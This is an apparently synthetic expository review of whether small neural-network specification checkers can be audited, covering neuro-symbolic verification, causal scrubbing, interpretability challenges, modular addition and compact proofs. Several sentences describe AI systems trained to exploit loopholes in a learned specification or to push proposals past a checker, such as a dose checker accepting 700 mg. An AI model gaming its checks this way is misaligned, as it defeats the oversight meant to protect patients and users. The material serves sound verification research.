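# Whether small neural networks used as specifications can be fully understood

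## What a specification classifier is and what full understanding would mean

A specification classifier, or checker, is a neural network whose output, acceptable or unacceptable, defines correct behaviour for another system. To prove that an AI system behaves well, engineers need a precise definition of good behaviour. They can write some properties as formulas, but not properties such as "stops at stop signs" or "does no harm", so some researchers train a second, usually smaller network to recognise the property and put that network into the formula. Because the resulting proof is only as good as the checker, it matters whether people can audit a compact checker completely, by reading its weights, proving bounds on its behaviour or converting it into rules.

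### Why anyone specifies with a network

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has some property on every input in a given set, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tried. For neural networks, the property is usually local robustness, meaning that no small change to a given input changes the output. According to *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025), the focus is this narrow because it is often impractical or impossible to state what a network should do with images and text, while robustness needs only a starting input and a permitted distance. The field's standard specification language allows linear constraints on the inputs and outputs of one network. It cannot refer to a second network, a limit that the CAISAR tool removes.

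A network receives a camera image as a list of pixel values, and no range of pixel values amounts to "stop sign". *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls this distance between the objects people reason about and the vectors a network receives the "embedding gap". Text is even harder because, as *NLP Verification* (2024) points out, no general procedure can compute whether two sentences mean nearly the same thing, so a perfect translation from sentences to numbers is impossible.

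The concept of "harm" is itself unsettled. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems that come with quantitative safety guarantees, discusses a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about the edge cases. The proposal ranks specifications from Level 0, where there is none, to Level 7, which encodes everything humans might want. A Level 4 specification is a logical formula containing neural networks that nobody has interpreted, while at Level 5 humans have audited every part. A complete audit of the checker would in effect raise a specification from Level 4 to Level 5.

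### The checker inside the formula

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, worked the idea out for a self-driving car. A network f takes the picture x from the front camera and outputs a command such as "left" or "decelerate". The car must slow down whenever a stop sign appears. To state this in pixels, someone would have to capture the position, shape, angle and colour of every possible stop sign, and anyone able to do that would not need machine learning to find stop signs. The proposal is to train a separate network g that outputs "yes" when it detects a stop sign, and to write:

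if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate.

Proving this takes three steps. The verifier gives every neuron in both networks a variable that stands for its output, and adds a constraint that ties the variable to the neurons feeding it. It joins all these constraints into one formula, together with the negation of the property. A solver then searches for values that satisfy the whole formula, which would be an image on which g outputs "yes" and f does something other than brake. If the solver shows that no such image exists, the property holds for every image. If it finds one, that image is a counterexample. The solver treats the neurons of g exactly like those of f, and takes g's verdicts as given. (The method differs from that of Geng, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, who read specifications from the activation patterns of the network under test and need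 no second network as judge.)

In general form, g scores an input together with the system's output, and the specification reads:

for every x in a set X, g(x, f(x)) ≥ t,

where t is a threshold. The stop-sign rule fits this form if the score is high whenever there is no detected sign or the car brakes. Now let A be the set of input-output pairs that the checker accepts, and W the set that people want accepted. The proof establishes that every pair (x, f(x)) lies in A. It establishes that every pair lies in W only if A is contained in W, at least for the pairs f can produce. When g accepts a bad pair, the theorem remains true and f remains free to produce that pair. The opposite mistake, rejecting good outputs, costs usefulness and not safety.

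Something close to this happened in the paper's own experiments. Xie and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits and on German traffic signs, with the sign images shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. One property required f to output a given class whenever g detected it. For the digits, the verifier found counterexamples in every run except one that hit the time limit. For the traffic signs, it proved the property for every network. In the published version of the paper, Xie and colleagues say they believe this happened because g did not detect the class at such low resolution, so the property's condition never held and the property was vacuously true. The proofs were valid but did not show whether f could recognise a traffic sign. appliedAI's short review of the work, *Neuro Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, describes defining, training and verifying the reference network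 as a challenge in its own right.

A checker's rare errors also matter more than their frequency suggests, because training can steer a system towards them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) warned that models trained to be easy to verify may exploit loopholes in a learned specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* makes the same point through Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A stand-in for "harm" may match human judgement well in ordinary situations but differ from it when a capable system optimises for a high score.

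### What is inside a small checker

An invented example is small enough to show everything. Suppose an AI system proposes drug doses, and a checker reads two numbers, the patient's weight w in kilograms and the proposed dose d in milligrams. The checker has two neurons, a and b:

a = ReLU(d − 2w)

b = ReLU(d − 500)

score = 3b − a, and the checker accepts the dose if the score is at least 0.

ReLU returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Each neuron multiplies the inputs by some numbers (the weights), adds a constant (the bias) and applies ReLU. The output adds up the results in the same way. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. This checker has nine, counting those equal to zero.

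In a real checker, training sets these numbers. It starts from random values, compares the network's verdicts on a set of examples with the correct labels, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many repetitions, the verdicts mostly match the labels. The parameters then contain some rule that no person wrote, and an auditor has to recover it.

Each ReLU neuron in such a network is either on (positive output) or off (zero), and as long as the pattern of on and off stays the same, the score is a linear function of the inputs. The input space therefore splits into pieces, called linear regions, with one linear formula on each. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, work through a network with two inputs and six neurons. Six neurons allow 64 patterns, but only seven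 occur in this network. They also found six definitions of "linear region" in use, which give this network between three and seven regions.

For patients under 250 kg the dose checker has three regions, and a table can hold its entire behaviour.

| Proposed dose | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| d at most 2w | 0 | accept |
| d above 2w, up to 500 | 2w − d | reject |
| d above 500 | 2d + 2w − 1500 | reject below 750 − w, accept from there up |

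The last row is a serious fault. For a patient of 70 kg the checker rejects 150 mg and accepts 700 mg.

### Three grades of understanding

"Understanding" a checker can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is easily mistaken for evidence of another.

An account of the mechanism describes the steps by which the network computes its verdict. For the dose checker, the account might be that neuron a lowers the score according to how far the dose exceeds 2 mg per kilogram, while neuron b raises the score only for doses above 500 mg. An auditor could have this correct account, assume b is a harmless leftover of training, and never work out what the two neurons do together at 700 mg.

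A guarantee over all inputs is a proved statement of what the network does on every input in a stated set. For example, for patients under 250 kg and doses up to 500 mg, the checker accepts a dose exactly when it is at most 2 mg per kilogram. The proof is short because b is zero throughout that range. The statement is false without the 500 mg limit, so the guarantee depends on the choice of set. A solver can also establish a guarantee by proving that no counterexample exists, without explaining how the network works.

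A network agrees with the intended rule if it follows the rule its users wanted. Suppose the physicians wanted a lower limit for patients with failing kidneys. Kidney function is not among the checker's inputs, so it accepts doses that would injure those patients, even though the guarantee still holds. Examining the nine parameters would not reveal what the physicians wanted.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The data supported this because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have lost the treatment that kept their risk low. Someone reading the rule would see the problem only if they knew how hospitals treat these patients.

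Lipton also distinguishes two senses in which a model can be transparent, and both affect what an account of the mechanism must include. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The dose checker is both. The traffic-sign checker of Xie and colleagues had 256 inputs and three hidden layers of five neurons, or roughly 1,350 parameters. One verdict takes 1,340 multiplications, which a person doing one every ten seconds would finish in under four hours. They would still have very little idea of the reason for the verdict, because the weight on a single pixel means nothing in isolation. Lipton's definition of decomposability rules out models whose inputs are not themselves interpretable, which is a problem for any checker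 that reads pixels, or a list of numbers computed from text by another network.

### The baseline that testing sets

An audit that studies the checker's weights and internal activity has to be judged against simply running the checker on examples and counting mistakes. Suppose the true error rate is p and the tests are independent random draws. The chance that n tests all find no mistakes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any error rate above 3/n would produce at least one mistake in more than 95% of such test runs. So if 10,000 tests find no mistakes, we can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Drug regulators rely on the same calculation, called the rule of three, for side effects that no trial participant had, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety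 signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence.

Ruling out common errors takes relatively few tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from the research arm of a security company, calculates that 299 prompts with no harmful response are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1% at the usual 5% significance level. The number of tests needed rises in proportion as errors become rarer, so ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million tests with no failures. Kaur also compares a given harm rate with one half as large. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts with no harmful response shift the odds between the two rates by less than a factor of two.

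Testing has one advantage over a proof about weights. Someone must decide the correct verdict for each test, so passing every test is direct evidence that the classifier agrees with the intended rule, at least if the labellers understood that rule.

The bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. If the dose checker correctly judges all of 10,000 past prescriptions, none above 500 mg, the 3/n bound is valid for prescriptions like those. It doesn't cover a 700 mg dose, which a system trained to get its proposals past the checker might well propose. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves more generally that when the tests are expected to contain only a handful of inputs from some context that matters in deployment, no method that looks at outputs alone can reliably estimate the risk there. In the paper's mathematical model, access to the network's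 internals removes this limit. Inspection is therefore worth the effort where it yields an error bound well below 3/n, or a statement about inputs that the test sample was unlikely to contain.

### The argument for optimism

It is reasonable to expect a small checker to allow such an inspection. Its task is narrow because it only has to recognise acceptable outputs, not produce them. Its few parameters leave little room for complicated behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances. The traffic-sign checker has 15 hidden neurons, which can be on or off in at most 32,768 combinations. Each combination has its own linear formula, and a computer could go through them all. Lipton thought a compact network could be more transparent than a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests that automated tools might convert what a network has learned into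 ordinary code that people can verify.

The argument assumes that a small checker can work, and that a person can understand whatever is small enough to list. The maximum number of patterns doubles with each added neuron. The checker that Xie and colleagues trained to recognise a single handwritten digit has 30 hidden neurons, which allow more than a billion patterns, and classifiers that judge harm in text are typically far larger.

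## Case reports: small trained classifiers taken apart by hand

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, trained a small network to classify strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced, then tried to explain each step of its computation. Of the networks that researchers have taken apart by hand, this one is probably the closest to a specification classifier. Unlike harm, balance has an exact definition, and a few lines of ordinary code can check it. The network classifies 99.99% of random strings correctly.

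### How the parenthesis checker reaches a verdict

The network is a transformer, the design that also underlies large language models. It keeps a list of numbers for each position in the string. Components called attention heads each give every position a weighted average of information from the others. Layers of ordinary neurons then process each position separately. This transformer has three layers with two heads each, and its classification comes from a marker before the first parenthesis.

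A person could check a string by reading it from right to left, adding one for every ")" and subtracting one for every "(". The total must end at zero (the count test) and never drop below zero (the horizon test). The string "())" fails the count test. The string "())(" passes it but fails the horizon test immediately, because nothing closes its last parenthesis.

Redwood concluded that the network does nearly the same thing with proportions. Let p(i) be the share of "(" among the parentheses from position i to the end. The count test then requires p(1) = 1/2, and the horizon test requires p(i) ≤ 1/2 at every position. The proposed mechanism has five steps:

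1. At each position, one head in the first layer averages over everything from there to the end. Each "(" contributes a fixed list of numbers v, and each ")" contributes almost exactly the opposite list. The average is therefore about (2p(i) − 1) × v, which encodes the proportion as a distance along one direction.
2. Neurons in the first two layers turn the proportion into a yes or no. At the first parenthesis they compute the count test, and at every position they compute the horizon test for that position.
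3. One head in the second layer and one in the third copy the result of the count test to the marker.
4. The other head in the third layer looks for positions where the horizon test failed and passes any failure on to the marker.
5. The last step accepts the string only if neither test has failed.

Strings that fail only the horizon test pass the count test, so the third-layer head that handles the count test should not push the verdict towards "unbalanced" for them. On about half of these strings it did, so it must respond to something besides the count.

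### Testing the explanation by swapping activity

To find out how much was missing, the team used a method that Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced. Suppose a head really reports only whether a string passes the horizon test. Its output on one passing string should then be interchangeable with its output on any other passing string. Causal scrubbing makes all the swaps of this kind that an explanation permits, at the same time:

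1. Draw a random string and note its correct label.
2. For each part of the network that the explanation calls important, draw another string that agrees with the original on the feature this part supposedly computes. Insert the part's output on that other string.
3. For the remaining parts, insert their output on a string drawn without restriction.
4. Let the network finish the calculation, and compare its verdict with the label from the first step.

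If the explanation is correct, the network should do as well as before. Redwood measured its performance by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A confident correct verdict has a loss near zero and a confident mistake has a large one. The score is called loss recovered:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss after swapping − original loss) / loss with verdicts shuffled at random.

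The loss was 0.0003 originally and 4.30 after shuffling. The table gives the main results, plus a row for a baseline that ignores its input and always assigns "balanced" a probability of 26%, the share of balanced strings in the data.

| What the explanation specifies | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads carry the count and horizon tests | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The same, but the count heads also check that the string starts with "(" | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
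| Also how the count heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Instead, how the horizon head gets its information, position by position | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Both sets of details | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Constant guess of 26% | 0.573 | 87% | 74% |

The correction in the second row fixed a real error. A string that starts with ")" can never balance, and the network checks for this separately even though the other two tests would catch it. The score of 88% did not reveal the error, because the features "equal counts" and "equal counts and starts with an opening parenthesis" agree on most strings, and causal scrubbing barely penalises an explanation that confuses two closely correlated features.

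The score then fell as the explanation became more detailed. The most detailed version lets the method combine the network's activity on up to 51 different strings in a single run. Most of these feed the horizon head, which rejects a string if any position signals a failure. With up to 40 positions drawn independently, there is often at least one stray failure signal, so the scrubbed network rejects many balanced strings. The score was also low partly because the first-layer head gives some weight to positions before the current one as well as to those after it. Accounting for this raised the score of the position-by-position explanation from 77% to 84%.

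One author later commented that the most detailed explanation leaves the network with a loss of 1.22, higher than the 0.573 from a constant guess. On Redwood's scale the constant guess would recover 87%, so even the first explanation in the table barely beats it. The author still considered the result meaningful, because the network is extremely confident and its confident mistakes after swapping add a lot to the loss. The author expected that rescaling the outputs to make them less confident would bring the loss well below that of the constant guess. The accuracy figures give this some support, since 82% is better than the 74% from always answering "unbalanced". Tao Lin, who wrote the software for the experiments, replied that nobody else should be expected to care about such numbers without very extensive justification.

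The percentage of loss recovered therefore does not measure how much of the network people understand. It can even rise for bad reasons. When Redwood split the horizon head's inputs into smaller pieces and drew each from a different string, the explanation became more specific and its score rose from 77% to 84%. The team judged the improvement illegitimate because mixing the pieces had averaged away a signal that the explanation did not account for. They suggested letting an adversary choose which of the permitted swaps to make.

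*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) tested the method on small artificial computations with known workings. In one example, the task is to say whether two binary digits differ. The computation returns the first digit, but the explanation being tested is that it returns the second. Both answers are wrong on half of all inputs. Scrubbing improves the output on some inputs and worsens it on others, so the average loss stays the same and the false explanation recovers 100% of the loss. Such cancellation is most likely when a network makes many mistakes, so it is a minor concern for the parenthesis checker on random strings. Checking the loss on individual inputs would reveal it.

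Causal scrubbing has another limitation, which matters however accurate the checker is. If an explanation treats a block of the network as one step, scrubbing tests only whether the block computes the right result on the available data. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes an explanation as "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it", since the block may do something else on other inputs.

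One of the developers of causal scrubbing, commenting on these results, regretted having presented the method as a test of explanations. The developer wrote that it would have been better to say that the method computes a strong prediction from an explanation, which people can then compare with what the network does. A wrong prediction is evidence against the explanation, but a false explanation can also lead to a correct one. The developer was still unsure how bad a middling score is.

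Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) have since developed a general theory for this kind of work in *Causal Abstraction*. They describe its aim as finding intelligible algorithms that are faithful simplifications of a network. The parenthesis checker had an intelligible algorithm from the start, but the difficulty was its faithfulness, since small inaccuracies in each part added up when the parts were combined.

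### From the mechanism to possible failures

The most useful thing an auditor could learn from reading a checker is an input on which it fails. Redwood's network struggles with some strings in its training data that had also fooled other networks, but these were found by attacking those networks rather than by reading this one. The team left them out of its experiments, partly because the network's performance on them would have been much harder to explain. It mentioned predicting failing inputs as a possible use for a more exact account of the mechanism.

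The account does suggest where to look. One example is a string of 40 parentheses, "())(" followed by 18 opening and 18 closing parentheses. It starts with "(" and has 20 of each kind, so it passes the count test. It fails the horizon test only at the fourth position, where 19 of the 37 remaining parentheses are "(", a proportion of 0.514, barely above the limit of 0.5.

The leak in the first-layer head makes the margin even smaller. Suppose the head gives 5% of its weight at this position to the three earlier parentheses, one of which is "(". The proportion it computes is then 0.05 × 1/3 + 0.95 × 19/37, or about 0.5045. The neurons would have to reject this value and accept 0.5, which occurs at neighbouring positions. For the short string "())(", the proportion at the last position is close to 1. Long strings with one shallow violation near the beginning are therefore good candidates for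 unbalanced strings that the network might accept.

The 5% figure is invented, and the calculation shows only that the margin is thin. Running the network once on this string would show whether it gets the string wrong, but random testing is unlikely to produce it. Proving that the checker never accepts an unbalanced string would require bounding both what the neurons do with every value near 0.5 and all the small effects that the explanation leaves out.

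### Two networks with hidden rules

The parenthesis team knew the intended rule before it examined the network. In 2023 Stephen Casper, then a researcher at MIT, tested whether people could recover a rule they had not been told. He trained two networks on labelling rules he had made up, then published the networks but not the rules. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn won both challenges, after about 24 working hours on each.

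One network sorted small images of handwritten digits into two classes, with about 96% accuracy on new images. Casper later disclosed the classification rule in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*. The rule added up the pixel-by-pixel differences between each image and one particular picture of a "1". Images very close to this picture or very far from it belonged to class 1, and those at a medium distance belonged to class 0.

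Heimersheim and Hobbhahn studied a late layer of 200 neurons. When they plotted its activity along its two main directions of variation, the images formed a V, with class 0 at the point and class 1 along the two arms. They found 48 neurons that respond to images resembling the "1" and 31 that respond to images resembling its photographic negative. The other 121 do nothing useful. If either group responds strongly enough, the network outputs class 1.

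The solvers' version of the rule subtracts one half from each pixel of the "1", multiplies the result by the corresponding pixel of the image, and adds up the products. This is almost equivalent to Casper's rule. For an image pixel x between 0 and 1 and a template pixel c that is exactly 0 or 1, the difference |x − c| equals c − 2x(c − 1/2). Summed over the image, the distance is therefore a constant minus twice the solvers' score, so a medium distance corresponds to a medium score. The two rules differ only because the template also contains grey pixels.

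The recovered rule agreed with the network on 96.2% of images. When the solvers swapped neuron activity in ways their explanation allowed, 93% to 94% of the classifications stayed the same. Casper counted this as a clear success for taking networks apart. But he had published the picture of the "1" as a hint, and he reports that one person found the rule by playing with the model, without examining its mechanism. He believes the winners would have succeeded without the hint.

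The other network was a one-layer transformer that took two whole numbers x and y, each from 0 to 112, and output 0 or 1. Its hidden rule was a small program that keeps a running score. The score goes up by 3 if x² < 200√y, and down by 2 if y² < 600√x. The program then rounds x^1.5 down to a whole number, divides that by 8, and adds the remainder minus 5 to the score. If the score is now below −3 and x + y is less than 133, it adds 5.5. The label is 1 if the final score is at least 0.

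Casper trained the network on half of the 12,769 possible pairs. It answered correctly on 98.6% of all the pairs, but nobody recovered the program from it. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn argued that the network did not contain the program. In their account, the network adds a learned number for x to a learned number for y, computes a second sum the same way from different learned numbers, and answers 1 if both sums exceed their thresholds. The learned numbers follow no formula, and they concluded that the network had stored the table of answers in compressed form and filled the gaps by interpolating between neighbours.

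The solvers reached this account by simplifying the network. Its attention heads give x and y weights that vary with the input, and the solvers fixed these weights at their averages. The simplified network agreed with the original on 92.9% of inputs, so they treated the variation as noise. The two-threshold rule agreed with the simplified network on 97.9% of inputs and with the original on 91.5%. Casper declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk" because the solution explained the network but did not give the program he had asked for.

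Later in 2023 an independent researcher spent about a month on the same network and disagreed. In a grid of the answers with a row for each x, every row follows one of six patterns, such as all 1s, or 0s up to some value of y and 1s from there on. The researcher found families of neurons that seem to build these patterns. One family pushes a whole row towards 1, another pushes the left part of a row towards 0, and two more push the right part towards 0 or towards 1. With one neuron from each family left on and the other 1,020 in the layer switched off, the network still gave its original answer on 98.7% of inputs.

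The researcher also thought attention mattered more than the winners had acknowledged. Two of the eight heads seemed to carry information about y. When only these two ran normally and the other six were fixed at their averages, the network gave its original answer on 98.9% of inputs.

The two accounts partly describe different stages of the calculation, so both could be partly right. But they differ on whether the attention heads do anything interesting, and whether the network has a coherent procedure or merely a compressed table. The winners' account had passed causal scrubbing, with 94.1% of labels correct after all the permitted swaps, compared with 98.6% for the intact network. As the independent researcher observed, if that account is wrong, the best available test missed the error. The newer account had no comparable test. Its author had built a similar network by hand to show that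 the mechanism could work, but admitted that this did not prove the trained network works that way.

The four neurons disagree with the network on about 166 of the 12,769 pairs, while the network disagrees with the hidden rule on about 179. An explanation that misses about as many cases as the network gets wrong may not account for any of the errors, and in a checker the errors are what an auditor wants to find. Casper similarly complained that the winning solution did not explain why the network's mistakes cluster along the curved boundaries between regions. Running this network on every pair gives a complete statement of its behaviour, and so a guarantee over all inputs, but does not explain the mechanism.

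### Modular addition and its several algorithms

The best-known success of this kind involves addition that wraps around, like the hours on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The network first memorised its training examples and only much later began to answer new ones correctly. The team wanted to know what it had learned in between.

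They found trigonometry. The network represents each number a as a point on a circle, at the angle wa, where w is a multiple of 2π/113. To add two numbers it adds their angles, using identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

The network then gives every possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). The cosine has its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder. With only the slowest circle, where w = 2π/113, the answer next to the correct one would score 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. The network therefore adds up the scores from several circles with different values of w, because a wrong answer that scores well on one circle scores badly on another.

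The evidence for this was unusually good. Redwood Research reports that removing the few frequencies in the explanation greatly increased the loss, while removing other frequencies at random had no effect. A researcher later tested the explanation with a hand-made version of causal scrubbing and reported that it held up quite well.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that many networks trained on modular addition do not learn the method just described, which they call the "clock". Their alternative, the "pizza" method, finds the midpoint between the two points on the circle. On a twelve-hour face, the midpoint between 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 4, and doubling this gives 8, the correct sum. The midpoint between 9 and 11 lies in the opposite direction, at 10, and doubling this gives 20, which is also 8 o'clock. The network therefore has to treat opposite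 directions alike.

The pizza method gets no signal from a circle when the two inputs lie opposite each other, as 1 and 7 do, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. In general, the signal on each circle is proportional to |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, and when it is weak the network must rely on other circles. The strength of a clock network's answer does not depend on a − b in this way, which let the researchers tell the two methods apart. Small changes in a network's design or random starting values could change which method it learned. Some networks ran several imperfect versions in parallel, and others used more complicated procedures.

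McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the apparently different solutions are versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which reconstructs a number from partial information about its remainders. But to predict which inputs give a particular network a faint signal, an auditor would still need to know whether it uses the clock or the pizza algorithm. The auditor therefore cannot assume that an explanation of one trained checker also holds for another with the same task and accuracy, or for the same checker after retraining.

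### What the choice of task hides

These cases show that training can produce networks whose mechanism people can describe in a page, with most of the description surviving deliberate attempts to break it. They also show that inspection can correct a plausible explanation. Redwood Research tested a popular account of how a two-layer language model continues repeated text, in which the model finds the previous occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever came after it. This account recovered only 35% of the loss, but 86% after the team added several more pathways.

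We cannot tell from these cases how often such an effort succeeds. Redwood chose parentheses because a simple algorithm solves the task, and explained the network only on the inputs it handles almost perfectly. Modular addition has a compact solution that mathematicians already knew. Casper compares choosing such tasks to searching under a streetlight. His challenges removed part of this bias because the solvers could not choose the task. He says that several other people attempted them and got stuck, and a count of published solutions would leave those attempts out. He also describes his own two networks as "completely toy". AlgZoo, a 2026 collection of very small networks offered as open problems, also gives solvers networks that someone else picked.

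People who have done this work disagree about how far it can go. Buck Shlegeris, one of the developers of causal scrubbing, wrote in a later review that its main contribution was negative results, which led Redwood to give up interpretability research a few months later. He still considers the causal scrubbing score the most reasonable measure available. He thinks explanations score badly because they are unimpressive, and that nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy size. He would rather judge methods that use a network's internals by how well they perform a practical task. Another researcher replied that causal scrubbing had been used on many small models with decent success, citing modular addition and the solutions to Casper's challenges.

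For anyone checking a network, the important difference may be the kind of task rather than the number of parameters. Casper argues that interest in networks like the modular adder encourages the belief that networks generally learn programs, when many of them interpolate between examples. The parenthesis and addition networks had short exact rules to learn. So did Casper's transformer, but the winning team found only a compressed table. The labels for a harm classifier come from human judgements that no known short program reproduces. A correct account of such a classifier might be a long list of learned associations, and an auditor would have to compare each one with what people mean by harm.

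## Proofs and estimates that measure how complete an explanation is

A false explanation can score well under causal scrubbing. Two newer methods use a harder test, in which the explanation must let someone work out the network's accuracy from its weights. One method requires a proof, and the other requires an estimate at least as good as ordinary testing would give.

### Compact proofs

Running a small network on every possible input and recording the results proves exactly how accurate it is, but this proof is extremely long. A proof that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work but is uninformative. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, reasoned that someone who understands a network should be able to skip most of the inputs, and so write a proof that is shorter than the first and more informative than the second.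 They judge a proof by its length, which is roughly the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the bound, and by its tightness, which is the proved accuracy divided by the true accuracy.

Their networks read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and the team could not have run every input for sequences longer than four. Each network is a transformer with one attention head, no layers of ordinary neurons and about 8,300 parameters. The team trained 151 of them from different random starting values, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

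The head gives each number a weight that grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1, then copies the numbers into the output in proportion to their weights. If the two largest numbers are 40 and 38, the 40 gets about twelve times the weight of the 38. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does a side path that carries the last number past the head.

The first shortcut relies on how attention averages. For the sequence 20, 31, 45, 12, for example, the team proved that the network must answer correctly if it does so on certain simpler sequences. These keep the largest number (45) and the last one (12), and contain at most one other number from the original. Checking only such sequences takes about four million times fewer operations than running every input, and still proves an average accuracy of 95.3%.

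Every proof also needs values for the parts of the network that the explanation does not cover. Causal scrubbing draws these values at random, but Gross and colleagues assume the worst possible ones. Mistakes therefore cannot cancel out the way they did for the false explanation of the two binary digits. A false explanation can produce a weak lower bound on accuracy, but never one above the true accuracy.

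Shorter proofs use more of the explanation. They treat all small enough numbers as one group, or replace the attention weights with a single pattern that depends only on the number's size. The last column of the table gives what the team calls unexplained dimensionality, the count of free numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the explanation is right.

| What the proof uses | Operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
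|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Also groups the small numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Also replaces the attention weights with one pattern | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Also simplifies the side path | 2²¹ | 61.0% | 2¹³ |

The team tried 102 proof strategies, 100 of which were variants of the shorter kind. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained and to give looser bounds. Proofs of equal length tended to give tighter bounds when the explanation was better, meaning that the network's attention weights came closer to the single pattern. In the clearest case, though, this closeness accounted for only about 41% of the variation.

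The bound also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. Suppose two parts of a network contribute 10 and −10 to a score in one situation, and −10 and 10 in another. The total is always zero, but a proof that adds the minimum of each part gives a lower bound of −20. Gross and colleagues avoid some of this loss by moving the predictable portion of one part into the other before taking minimums. Without this step, the 70.2% in the table falls to 34.9%. In a variant that simplifies only the side path, a cruder way of bounding the leftover terms reduces the result from 63.3% to 0.0003%. The explanation is the same in each comparison, so a low bound may reflect a loose proof rather than a lack of understanding.

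### Why small errors grow

The attention weights come from multiplying several matrices (tables of learned numbers). Replacing their product with the single pattern causes only a small error. A shorter proof would simplify each matrix separately, without multiplying them, but must then assume that the leftover errors combine in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues found that this made the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error and the accuracy bound worthless.

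In the real network, the leftovers do not line up like this. Proving this seems to require doing the multiplication, which the proof was supposed to avoid. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such noise does not build up. If they are right, an auditor could understand all the parts of a checker that have a describable purpose and still be unable to prove much about the checker.

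Even the 95.3% bound is weak by the standards of testing. It allows an error rate of up to 4.7%, about 60 times the true rate, and by the rule of three, 64 random tests without a mistake would give the same bound with 95% confidence. But the proof also shows that the network is correct on particular inputs, so an auditor could set these aside and run the network on the remaining 5%.

### Two explanations that yielded no bound

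A failed proof can still be informative. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used compact proofs to examine a disagreement about how networks combine rearrangements. The network is given two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and must name the one that results from doing both in turn, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Chughtai and colleagues had proposed that such networks represent rearrangements as matrices and multiply them. Stander and colleagues had argued that the networks instead sort rearrangements into classes, with each neuron treating members of the same class alike.

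Wu and colleagues found a structure that both accounts had missed. Each neuron's weights come from a small set of vectors, and the rearrangements only swap these vectors with one another. In one common case, the vectors are five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. If a network had exactly this structure, its score for a proposed answer would depend only on how that answer differs from the correct one. The network would then behave the same way on all 14,400 inputs, so running it on one would check them all.

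A trained network has the structure only approximately, so the proof takes four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that has the structure exactly.
2. Calculate the margin by which the idealised network scores the correct answer above every other.
3. For each input, bound how far the scores of the trained network can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than this difference. The trained network must be right on all of them.

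The team trained 100 networks. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks but guaranteed nothing for about half. A proof based on the classes of rearrangements gave an accuracy bound of 0% for every network, and the team could not get a useful bound from the matrix account either.

Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks without a good bound did not fit the new explanation. In some, a vector that should have been the same across a group of neurons varied, and others lacked some of the required neurons. Leaving these networks out raised the average bound from 50.4% to 91.7%. The team says it discovered the gaps in its understanding by trying and failing to prove bounds. Experiments on the networks' internal activity would probably not have exposed them. When the team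 repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not be working as Stander and colleagues had described, the results were in the same direction as before.

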